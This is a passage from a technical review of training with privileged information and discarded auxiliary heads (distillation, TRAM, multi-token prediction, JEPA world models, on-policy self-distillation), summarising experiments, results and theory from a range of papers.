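| A noise-free copy of the input | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three variables that decide every label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
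| Three deciding variables, chosen afresh for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

Distillation worked when the student could compute the teacher's inputs from its own. The distance to the boundary is a weighted sum of the student's inputs, and the three variables that decide every label are among those inputs. The student with noisy inputs could not remove the noise, and its two-point gain was not statistically significant. Distillation also failed when the three relevant variables differed between examples, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues attribute to the student's linear form. However, a more flexible student could not have come close to the teacher either, because $x$ contains no information about which three variables matter for a given example.

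*Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) describes TRAM, a method that transfers privileged information through a shared trunk instead of soft labels. Two heads attached to the trunk both predict the label. The first receives the trunk's output and the privileged information, while the second receives only the trunk's output. Only the first head's gradient reaches the trunk. The second head learns to use whatever features the trunk has, and the developer keeps this head and discards the first.

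The aim is to protect the trunk from bad labels. If some annotators answer at random, a head that is given each annotator's identity can learn to discount their labels, so the trunk is under less pressure to fit them. To test this, Collier and colleagues trained networks on a sine curve in which 30% of the labels were random, with a privileged marker showing which ones. They then froze the trunks and fitted a new linear output to each. The trunk trained with the marker allowed an almost perfect fit to the average label at each point, while a trunk of the same size trained without it did substantially worse. In a classification version, agreement with the ideal classifier was 96.7% with the marker and 91.0% without it. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs labelled by many different people, details about the annotators raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%.

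Privileged information can also reduce accuracy if it reveals too much about the label. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) reports a test on a less noisy version of CIFAR-10H, where a network without privileged information reached 85.8% accuracy. TRAM reached 87.6% when the privileged input gave the annotator's label only for mislabelled examples. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when the input gave the label for every example, probably because the privileged head could copy the label, leaving almost no error for the trunk to learn from.

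### Whether the information causes the gains

Vapnik and Izmailov's framework requires a teacher that is more accurate than the student and a way to transfer the teacher's knowledge to the student, which receives only $x$. The teacher's accuracy is easy to check, but Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that existing theory mostly assumes that the transfer works. The fast rate for SVM+ relies on properties of SVMs that neural networks lack, the theory of generalized distillation assumes fast learning from soft labels, and Collier and colleagues' formal analysis covers only linear regression.

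Provodin and colleagues then reran the original experiments and found other explanations for the gains:

- **Small datasets.** In the simulation with noisy labels, distillation gave 95% accuracy against 87% for ordinary training on 200 examples. With 1,000 examples the gap was one point, and with 2,000 it was gone.
- **Short training.** Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also taught a student to read shrunken images of handwritten digits, using a teacher that saw them at full size. They stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues let all the models train for longer, the student's advantage quickly disappeared.
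- **Architecture.** On the sine curve, TRAM did just as well when zeros replaced the privileged marker. The extra head seems to have sped up training whatever information it received, and an ordinary network caught up after enough training.

Neither distillation nor TRAM produced a better model than ordinary training on any of four real datasets, which covered online shopping, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking. A teacher with access to the privileged information did better than ordinary training on all four. In the shopping data, where the task was to predict purchases and the privileged information included clicks, the teacher scored 73.2 on a measure of ranking quality. Ordinary training scored 63.1, and the distilled student and TRAM both scored 62.9.

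Replacing the marker with zeros is a strong control, similar to Caruana's shuffled targets, because it keeps the architecture and removes only the information. Collier and colleagues' own distillation results also show little benefit from privileged information. On a relabelled version of ImageNet, a large image collection, a student reached 72.7% with a privileged teacher and 72.6% with an ordinary one.

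Still, the theory predicts faster learning from few examples, so a gain that vanishes at 2,000 examples doesn't contradict it. The networks for the real datasets had only two layers, and Provodin and colleagues compared the models' predictions without examining their trunks. They say their results don't rule out transfer.

### Where a gain is provable

Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, prove that privileged information helps in one setting. Suppose a doctor wants to predict a patient's outcome $Y$ from a first visit $X_1$, and the records of past patients also include later visits $X_2, \dots, X_T$. Ordinary least squares fits $Y$ directly to $X_1$. Karlsson and colleagues instead fit each visit to the one before it and the outcome to the last visit, then multiply the fitted coefficients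 into a single rule that needs only $X_1$. The expected squared errors of the two estimates are related by

$$\text{error}_{\text{chained}} = \text{error}_{\text{direct}} - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{direct}} \mid \hat\theta_{\text{chained}})\right]$$

Variance is never negative, so the chained estimate is at least as good on average. With this estimate as the teacher in generalized distillation, the student's error lies between those of the two estimates.

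The proof requires each visit to depend linearly on the previous one alone, with Gaussian noise that is equally large in every direction. When these conditions fail, the chained estimate can be biased. For example, if $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = \sqrt{X_2}$ plus noise, with $X_1$ positive, the direct fit is correct but the chained fit is biased. Under the theorem's conditions, both methods estimate the same rule, and using the later visits only speeds up learning.

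Provodin and colleagues analyse a different linear case, in which the privileged features are statistically independent of $x$. In this case, distillation without extra unlabelled data makes the student's estimate slightly noisier. The two results are compatible because a first visit helps to predict the second, so a model can learn something from later visits about how to use the first. When the privileged features are independent of $x$, $x$ doesn't help to predict them, so a model can't learn about $x$ from them in this way.

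Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, separate the potential value of privileged information from the part that a deployed model can realise. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of a whole distribution over predictors, chosen after seeing the data, by comparing it with a distribution chosen beforehand. Let $r$ be a predictor's training error, and let $Z$ be the average of $e^{-\lambda r}$ over the earlier distribution, where $\lambda$ now sets how strongly errors count. $Z$ is large when many of the predictors considered at the start fit the data well. If $Z^*$ is the same quantity for predictors that also see the privileged information, the potential is

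$$\Delta Z = \log Z^* - \log Z$$

A positive $\Delta Z$ means that the error bound is tighter for a model that keeps its privileged input. To deploy such a model, the developer must convert it into one that takes only $x$ as input, for instance by averaging its predictions over the likely values of the missing input. Suppose this conversion increases the training error by $D$. If $\Delta Z > \lambda D$, the deployed model still has a tighter bound than one trained without the privileged input.

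In a test with eight data points from two overlapping clusters, where the privileged information was each point's cluster, $\Delta Z$ correlated strongly with the actual improvement on new data ($r = 0.91$) as the overlap varied. Bokov and colleagues chose examples in which the same parameters serve both models, so the tests did not examine what might be lost in a more complicated conversion. The condition $\Delta Z > \lambda D$ also compares only bounds on the error. Bokov and colleagues give stricter conditions under which the deployed model's true error is lower with high probability, but all these guarantees assume a bounded loss, which the experiments did not use. In the shopping data, the teacher was ten points ahead but the student gained none of that advantage, so realisation needs its own test.

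### What a student cannot imitate

Distillation has a limit that more data and longer training can't remove. Let $r$ now stand for the information hidden from the student, and let $q_r(a)$ be the probability that the teacher gives to token $a$ when it sees $r$. The student gives probability $p(a)$, which has to be the same for every $r$ that is compatible with its input. A common training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$, which is zero only when the two distributions match. Write $\bar q = \mathbb{E}_r[q_r]$ for the teacher's average prediction given what the student can see. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar q$ inside the logarithm splits the expected loss in two:

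$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\text{KL}(q_r \,\|\, p)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\text{KL}(q_r \,\|\, \bar q)\right] + \text{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

Only the second term depends on the student, and it is zero when $p = \bar q$, so the best possible student matches the teacher's average. No student can reduce the loss from the first term, which equals the mutual information between the teacher's token and the hidden information $r$, given the student's input. This measures how much knowing $r$ helps predict the teacher's token.

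Suppose a hidden fair coin decides which of two tokens the teacher gives 99%, with 1% for the other. The average is 50% for each, so that is the best the student can do. Its remaining loss is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and a fair coin carries 0.69 of them. The teacher is almost certain on every example, and the student that imitates it perfectly is as uncertain as it can be.

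Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, state this result for on-policy self-distillation, where the hidden information is a worked solution. They measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off a small Qwen3 model's attempts at mathematics problems partway and having the model continue with or without the solution. On attempts that had originally failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. Showing the model only the final answer raised its success rate on the failed attempts from 37% to 61%. Much of the teacher's advantage therefore came from knowing the answer, which the student would have to work out.

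These figures don't show how much of the advantage is impossible to learn, since a student might learn to find some of the missing steps itself. Hossain and colleagues also broke down the difference between the teacher's and student's predictions. About 55% came from a formatting template, 15% from the text surrounding the solution, and only 30% from the solution's content. The template and the surrounding text don't change with the hidden solution, so in principle the student can learn to imitate their effects. Researchers disagree about whether self-distillation makes models reason better in practice.

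Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that even a perfect teacher may transfer nothing to its student. In their construction, a response is a string of $T$ bits, and a verifier accepts it only if all the bits are the same. The student chooses each bit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher can see the student's complete response and outputs the last bit of that response at every position, so its own response always passes.

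Suppose we now train the student to match the teacher at each point in the student's response. The student has not yet sampled the last bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the earlier bits. Averaged over both possible values of that bit, the teacher's prediction is 50% for each, which is what the student already predicts. Distillation therefore changes nothing, even though the student could solve the task by repeating its first bit.

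Feng and colleagues also show when transfer occurs. They score each possible next token by the probability that the student would succeed after choosing it. If the teacher's changes to the student's predictions raise this score on average over the hidden information, the teacher's prediction averaged over that information raises it by the same amount. If this improvement also holds on average across the student's responses, a small enough step towards the averaged prediction will improve the student.

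### Features the student can compute

Imitation can reward a new feature only if the student can compute it from its own input. Suppose some detail of the prompt agrees with the hidden coin 80% of the time. The best student then assigns 79.4% probability to the token that the detail suggests, and its loss falls from 0.637 to 0.453 nats, which rewards representing the detail in the trunk. If no such detail exists, a new feature cannot reduce the loss, however strongly the teacher's output depends on the coin.

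The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a teacher has access to labels showing which documents are forged, and it warns about 99% of the forgeries and 1% of the genuine documents. If a tenth of the documents are forged and the text contains no clue, the best student warns about every document with a probability of 10.8%. This reflects how common forgeries are but doesn't help identify them. If the text does contain clues, training the student to imitate the teacher encourages it to detect them, if the network is capable of it. Feng and colleagues prove that the best student with limited capacity is the one that most closely approximates the teacher's average.

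Extra outputs have the same limit. Caruana's network had to predict lab results from what doctors knew before admission. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average result for patients with the same input.

TRAM may even make the trunk less likely to learn a planted feature, because it gives the privileged information directly to a head. If that head is told whether a document is forged, training puts less pressure on the trunk to infer it. A developer who wants the trunk to represent forgery should therefore train the network to predict the forgery label, or use the label to shape a teacher's answers.

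Even then, if all the forged documents in the training data happen to share an unusual layout, the trunk may learn to detect the layout instead.

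## Experiments that train an extra output and then discard it

GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2014, is a well-known early example of a deep network trained with extra outputs that its developers later discarded. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), Szegedy, Liu and colleagues attached two small classifiers to its middle layers, added their losses to the main loss with a weight of 0.3, and removed the classifiers after training. They hoped to strengthen the gradient in the lower layers and make the features there more useful. A year later, in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy and other co-authors reported that the extra classifiers made no visible difference early in training and raised accuracy slightly near the end. They concluded that the classifiers act as regularizers, which reduce overfitting, and that the original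 idea about lower-level features was probably wrong.

Game-playing agents gained more from extra outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained an agent to predict upcoming rewards and to change the pixels on its screen while it learned the game. It learned faster and scored higher than a similar agent without these tasks. Game scores don't show which features changed, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tried to find out by examining the trunk.

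### Predicting several tokens ahead

A language model normally learns to predict the next token. Multi-token prediction adds heads that predict later tokens from the same trunk. With $k$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of head $m$. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers with this loss and then generated answers with the first head alone, so the finished models work exactly like ordinary next-token models.

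In the simplest task, two chains of arrows lead away from a start node, and the model has to write out the chain that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because afterwards the model can follow the arrows. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes while it predicts each new one, so it can get most of the answer right without learning to choose a chain. Bachmann and Nagarajan described this failure in 2024 and called it the Clever Hans cheat.

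Models that learned to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy on five-node chains with half a million training examples. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two chains, regardless of the amount of data. Huang and colleagues built a second task to check whether the extra head helps only by blocking the cheat. In this task the path branches at every step, so copying arrows is never enough. Next-token training did better with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still outperformed it in most settings.

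The gain varies greatly between tasks. In 3-SAT, where a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 28.2% when predicting two tokens, 69.5% with three and 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, predicting two tokens made almost no difference, and predicting seven raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

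### How the second head trains the trunk

Huang and colleagues also worked out how a small transformer solves the chain task. The transformer has two attention layers, which copy information between positions in the input. Suppose the arrows are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the goal is 0 and the start is 3. The model receives the sequence 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3, which lists the arrows, then the goal, then the start, and it has to output 6.

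1. The first layer copies to each position the number just before it. The last position receives the goal, 0. The 0 in the arrow 6→0 receives 6.
2. From the last position, the second layer searches the list of arrows for the goal. It finds the 0 in 6→0 and reads the 6 that the first layer copied there.

The model thus works backwards from the goal, which is easy because only one arrow leads to it. A first theorem shows that the gradients of both heads' losses vanish when the attention follows this pattern. Even with this circuit, the ordinary head still makes errors on the final node, with almost no gradient to correct them.

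A next-token model of the same size could represent this circuit too, but next-token training doesn't produce it. The second head is trained to predict the goal, which is always one place before the end of the input. In the simplified model this head reads the first layer's output directly, so its gradient trains that layer without passing through the untrained second layer. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. They prove that the second head's loss alone drives the first layer to attend entirely to the previous position. If they then freeze the first layer and train the second on the ordinary head's loss, the second layer learns to search for the goal.

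With next-token training alone, the first layer receives its gradient through a second layer that initially averages over all positions. The correct middle node appears somewhere in the list of arrows, but never just before the end. Another theorem shows that the gradient therefore lowers $w(1)$ and raises $w(d)$ for larger distances, which pushes the first layer away from the circuit.

The theory simplifies training by updating the two layers in separate phases, whereas real training updates them together. It also partly builds in the separation of the gradients, because Huang and colleagues fixed each head to read from a single layer after seeing which layer it used in trained models. In an ordinary transformer, both heads read the top of the residual stream, which contains every layer's output. Huang and colleagues report the same attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer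 on graphs with five chains. Attention patterns are strong evidence in the two-layer model, where they determine the whole output, but an eight-layer model could show the same patterns and still rely on something else.

If the circuit does carry the computation, it should remain after the second head is discarded. The next-token gradient is zero at those weights, so further next-token training on the same task would leave the circuit in place, as it left the weights at $(1, 0)$ in the earlier worked example.

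Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a coarser method and found much less difference between the two kinds of model, with no internal differences that were consistent across their tasks. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much information the codes from before the model starts its answer give about its state when it chooses each later token. In both kinds of model, the early activations contained considerable information about later nodes. On paths of six nodes, multi-token training raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, but on paths of four nodes accuracy was 88% with it and 92% without it.

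These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' circuit. The codes summarise thousands of activations and could miss a change in where two layers attend. The graphs also differed from those in the two-chain task, with two correct paths and one false one, and next-token training already did much better on them. Still, accuracy on long paths rose greatly while this measure of planning changed only slightly.

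### What happens in larger language models

Gloeckle and colleagues (2024), who developed the parallel-head version of multi-token prediction, reported that it helps large models, especially with code. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes its benefit to smaller models as limited, and newer experiments support this. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh (2026) trained language models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters on the same 31.5 billion tokens of web text, with and without three extra heads. The heads made next-token prediction slightly worse at every size. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity (lower is better) rose from 10.57 to 10.89. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 56.8% with and without the heads.

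Teoh then discarded the heads from the largest models and fine-tuned them on next-token prediction alone. After 21 billion tokens of Python code, the model that had originally had the extra heads solved 31.7% of a set of programming problems within 16 attempts, compared with 28.9% for its control. After separate fine-tuning on mathematics, it scored about one point higher than the control on one benchmark and 1.6 points lower on another. The coding gain suggests that the heads' effect lasted well beyond their removal, although the comparison used only one model per objective.

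The extra heads also changed a part of the finished model that people can inspect directly. The main and extra heads share an output matrix that turns activations into token scores. Teoh measured the effective rank of this matrix combined with the scaling step just before it. The effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions used, was 496 in the next-token model and 131 in the multi-token model.

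To explain the mixed results, Teoh splits the extra loss's gradient in two. Let $W$ be the output matrix, $p$ the extra head's prediction for a token, and $x$ the token that actually occurs. Let $q$ be the prediction that the ordinary head makes for the same token later, once it has seen the words in between. The gradient at the extra head is

$$W^\top(p - x) = W^\top(p - q) + W^\top(q - x)$$

The first term pulls the extra head towards what the model itself will predict when it reaches that position. The second term, which makes up about 80% of the extra gradient that reaches the trunk, contains the ordinary head's error and the randomness of which token comes next. When Teoh shifted the trunk's output a small step in the direction favored by each term, the shift for the first term lowered the next-token loss and the shift for the second raised it.

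Removing the second term from the updates to the trunk and extra heads lowered perplexity to 10.74, raised average accuracy to 57.3% and restored the effective rank to 437. An extra head can therefore make the trunk worse even when its target is closely related to the main task, because much of its gradient is noise. Developers have another reason to use these heads, since released models such as DeepSeek-V3 can keep them to generate text faster.

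Extra heads can also help when developers add them after pretraining, although earlier attempts at this had failed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning*, added four heads to Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct. They first trained the heads with the rest of the model frozen. They then fine-tuned the model with a small weight on the extra losses, which they reduced during training, and discarded the heads at the end. Accuracy on the HumanEval programming test was 49.3%, compared with 40.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On a set of mathematics problems, it was 25.2%, compared with 23.7%.

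Chen and colleagues think the heads taught the model concepts that span several tokens, such as a bracketed expression in code. As evidence, they report a larger gain on programming problems with many such expressions (11.7 points) than on those with few (7.6 points). They judged it too difficult to investigate the model's internals directly. The schedule would fit the theory that an auxiliary loss has most of its lasting effect early in training, but they didn't compare the trunk before and after the losses faded.

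In *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) also removed extra token heads from a model that predicts a person's next actions from video. Their main gain of 7.3 percentage points is over earlier systems that differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the heads.

### Teaching a world model where things are

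A world model predicts how actions change a scene. LeWorldModel is a world model that uses JEPA, the architecture described earlier, and its representation of an image is called a latent state. A planner tries out many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted final state is closest to the latent state of a goal image. If the latent state leaves out an object, the planner can't take that object into account.

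In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) studied a simple game in which one ball bounces around by itself and the planner has to move another ball to a target. LeWorldModel's latent states barely reflected the controlled ball's position, even though the model includes a regularizer that stops it from giving every image the same latent state. The distance between two latent states had a correlation of 0.42 with the distance between the bouncing ball's positions, but only −0.01 with the distance between the controlled ball's positions. Zhu and colleagues call this laziness, because the model learns only what it needs to keep its prediction loss low.

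Their remedy is a small head that predicts the positions and sizes of the objects. If $b_i$ lists the position and size of object $i$ and $\Omega$ is a fixed set of frequencies, its target is

$$y = \sum_i \left[\cos(\Omega^\top b_i),\ \sin(\Omega^\top b_i)\right]$$

The sum stays the same if two identical objects swap places, so the head doesn't have to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues removed the head after training. They kept it to two layers because the laziness began to return with slightly deeper heads. Presumably a deeper head can do more to locate the objects itself, leaving less for the trunk to learn.

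| Task | Success without the head | Success with the head |
|---|---|---|
| One bouncing ball | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| Three bouncing balls | 2.7% | 81.2% |
| Six bouncing balls | 1.9% | 67.2% |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Two Room (moving through a doorway) | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Cube (moving a block in 3D) | 66.4% | 70.0% |

With one bouncing ball, the correlation for the controlled ball rose to 0.43, while the correlation for the bouncing ball fell to 0.33. This is better evidence than an ordinary probe score, because the planner ranks its options by exactly these distances. The explanation doesn't apply to every task. On Reacher and Cube, success rose by about four points even though the correlation with the objects' state was close to zero with and without the head.

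In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) show that how readable a quantity is from a model's representations can be only loosely linked to success at the task. They trained LeWorldModel with linear heads that predict the quantities that define success in each task, such as the positions of the robot's hand and of an object, and compared it with a control trained on the same data for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). In a cube-stacking task, the hand has to end up within 2 cm of its goal. A linear probe could locate the hand only to within 3.2 cm in the control, but to within 0.14 cm in the model trained with a hand-position head.

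A head that predicts a position almost guarantees a better probe score, since it trains the latent state to make that position linearly readable. But supervising the hand alone did not significantly change the success rate on the stacking task. Supervising both the hand and the cube raised it from 30.1% to 35.2%. On Push-T, supervising both the pusher and the block raised success by 3.5 points. In a task with a coffee machine, supervising the coffee pod alone raised success by 3.9 points, but supervising the hand as well removed the gain. When Hara and Suzuki supervised only the cube in a different world model, which had a frozen image encoder, success on the stacking task fell by 7.7 points.

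### A head that made no difference

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested a discarded head on LeWorldModel and found no effect they could attribute to it. They trained released versions of the model for five more epochs, either as before or with a head that predicted the physical state of the scene. They repeated this with three training seeds. To measure accuracy in physical units, they trained a separate decoder on the latent states of real images and applied it to the model's predictions.

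On Two Room, training with the head reduced the prediction error by 91.8%, which looks like a striking success. Training for the same five epochs without the head reduced it by 93.1%. The head made no clear difference to planning either:

| Task | Change in success with the head | Change in success with extra epochs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | +3.6 points | +4.9 points |
| Two Room | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |
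| Cube | +2.0 points | +1.1 points |

The confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of training included zero on all three tasks, but the intervals reached four or five points in either direction, so they don't exclude a small benefit. On Push-T, Cheung and He also found that reductions in prediction error after the first extra epoch did not correlate with planning success ($r = -0.01$ across 15 saved models).

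Cheung and He's results cast some doubt on the smaller gains that Zhu and colleagues report. When Cheung and He evaluated the same unmodified Push-T model with different random seeds for the planner, its success rate ranged from 84% to 96%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Zhu and colleagues averaged over five planning seeds. If their scores varied as much, each average would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and a gain of 4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Hara and Suzuki used 2,000 identical trials for each comparison, so chance in the trials is unlikely to explain their larger gains, but they trained only one model per condition.

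Noise of this size can't explain a rise from 1% to 92%. The ball experiments also differ from the null result in two ways that matter in theory. Zhu and colleagues used the head from the start of training, while Cheung and He added it, with a low learning rate, to models whose representations had already formed. In the ball game, the main loss had also left out something that the planner needed. An extra head probably matters most when it adds a feature that the trunk wouldn't learn from the main loss alone, and does so before the trunk's representation has formed.

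### Discarding a branch of computation

A developer can also discard a piece of computation without adding any head. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) trained models that keep a compact memory and update it as they read. Next-token prediction does little to train such a model to remember where someone left a key if the following text never mentions the key again.

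Kim and Kothari had the models read event logs from simulated text games. For two of the three models, LaCT and DeltaNet, they waited at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes in the game after a relevant event. They then copied the model's state and asked the copy a question, such as where the key is now. They used the error on the answer as an auxiliary loss and then discarded the copy, while the original went on reading without seeing the question. The gradient from the answer could still change how the model writes to and reads from its memory.

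The control models trained on the same events without questions. The BABILong test hides the facts needed to answer a question in long stretches of irrelevant text, and RULER includes tasks of finding a single item in a long text.

| Model | BABILong, events only | BABILong, with questions | RULER, events only | RULER, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT | 25.6% | 31.1% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
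| DeltaNet | 21.2% | 22.5% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| RWKV-7 | 22.6% | 27.2% | 68.8% | 75.8% |

DeltaNet's gain on BABILong was not statistically significant. In further tests, it got better at answering questions about documents but worse at retrieving several items at once. The branches also added computation that the control lacked, and each result comes from one training seed.

Better memory is only one possible explanation. Practice with questions also teaches a model to give short answers and stop, which helps on both tests. Kim and Kothari report that experiments comparing delayed with immediate questions had mixed results, so the delay itself may not matter. They didn't examine the memory directly to see whether the key's location survives for longer.

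### Controls and evidence from inside the models

| Study | What training used and then discarded | Comparison model | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Heads for later tokens | Next-token training on the same data, three runs | Attention patterns |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Heads for later tokens | Next-token training, several seeds | Information shared between compressed activations |
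| Teoh | Heads for later tokens | Next-token training on the same tokens | Rank of the output matrix, effect of each gradient term |
| Chen and colleagues | Heads for later tokens | Next-token fine-tuning on the same data | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Head for object positions | The same model without the head | Correlation between latent and physical distances |
| Hara and Suzuki | Linear heads for hand and object positions | Same data and epochs, one seed | Linear probe |
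| Cheung and He | Head for physical state | Same extra epochs, three seeds | Decoder for physical state |
| Kim and Kothari | Question branches | Same events without questions, less computation | None |

Models trained on the same data don't always use the same amount of computation. Teoh's largest model needed about 26% more computation per token with the extra heads than without them. Comparison with a model that has no extra head also can't separate the effect of the information in the head's targets from the head's other effects on training. A test like Caruana's would separate them, with a world model's head trained to predict object positions taken from other, randomly chosen images.

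None of the experiments in the table removed the new feature from the finished model and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. The ball game would be a good place to try this. If deleting the controlled ball's position from the latent states brought success back down to about 1%, while deleting random directions of the same size did not, the planner would clearly depend on the feature the trunk learned through the discarded head.

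These heads are all meant mainly to improve performance, whereas SIM-CoT uses a discarded decoder to tie a model's hidden reasoning steps to readable text. Hara and Suzuki's hand-position head may be the most encouraging result for safety monitoring, because it made a property more than 20 times easier to locate without changing the deployed model's architecture or the compute needed to run it. The head did not improve success on the stacking task.

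## Experiments with a teacher that sees more than the student

On-policy self-distillation gives the teacher some text that the student can't see, such as a worked solution, and needs no extra head or branch. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, count more than two hundred works on the idea by August 2026. Newer experiments suggest that, in mathematics at least, the student mostly learns a way of answering, although the usual interpretation is that it absorbs knowledge from the extra text.

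### How one training step works

Take a mathematics problem $x$ with a reference solution $s$. One step of the original method, OPSD, goes as follows:

1. The student reads $x$ and writes an answer $y$, which the developer cuts off after 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads $x$, $s$ and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the solution and what the student has written so far.
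3. The loss compares these probabilities with the student's own.
4. The optimizer updates the student's weights and leaves the teacher's alone.

If $p_t$ is the student's prediction at position $t$, $q_t$ is the teacher's and the answer has $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

The gradient for the student's score for token $v$ is proportional to $p_t(v) - q_t(v)$, so each step raises the scores of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers the others. The hope is that when the student has just made a sign error, a teacher that can see the solution will favor a word like "wait", and the update will make the student more likely to write it there too.

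Self-distillation is appealing because it supplies a target for every token in an answer. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for such problems, samples several answers and rewards the correct ones, so hundreds of tokens share a single reward. A related method, SDPO, replaces the reference solution shown to the teacher with feedback, such as the error message from running the student's program. Its teacher also changes slowly during training, so later steps distill a model that earlier steps have already altered.

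Robert and Qader report that OPSD raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 36.7% to 43.9% within 50 steps. The 43.9% comes from the best checkpoint, and the score at the end of training was 41.1%. They caution that the test has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds more than three points, and that changing the random seed used to generate answers can shift the score by 15 points. They also note that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models.

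Qwen3 models can write a long chain of reasoning before the answer (thinking mode) or skip it (direct mode). In the original experiments, the teacher ran in thinking mode and the student in direct mode, so the teacher differed from the student in its mode as well as in seeing the solution.

### Taking the solution away

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two differences. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the teacher in either mode, and gave the teacher the problem's own solution, no solution, or the solution to another problem. The table shows the student's average accuracy in direct mode on three competitions, where the untrained model scored 19.3%.

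| What the teacher saw | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Only the teacher's mode made a large positive difference. Students did no better when the teacher saw the correct solution than when it saw an irrelevant one, and they did best when it saw no solution at all. Students with a thinking teacher learned to think in the mode meant for answering directly. One sign of this was that they often wrote the marker that closes a block of reasoning, although they had never opened one. In some settings, this happened in up to 69.9% of answers.

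Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed version of the same control in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They wrote or extracted six kinds of reference text for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace averaging 4,916 tokens, and compared teachers that saw each kind with a teacher that saw no reference. They tested the students in thinking mode. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with the full trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant once they corrected for testing six kinds of reference.

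Their explanation is that both modes share the same weights, so a thinking teacher's scores on short, direct answers can also improve the student's thinking. The gains were largest on problems that the starting model failed to solve in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when thinking. This suggests that training makes an existing ability easier to reach.

The results also depend on the answers the student writes during training. When Zhang and colleagues had the student write long answers in thinking mode, training with the same teacher and references made performance worse instead of better, both in Qwen3-1.7B and in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. They also changed the length of the answers and the share of each answer covered by the training loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking mode.

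### Moving away from the teacher

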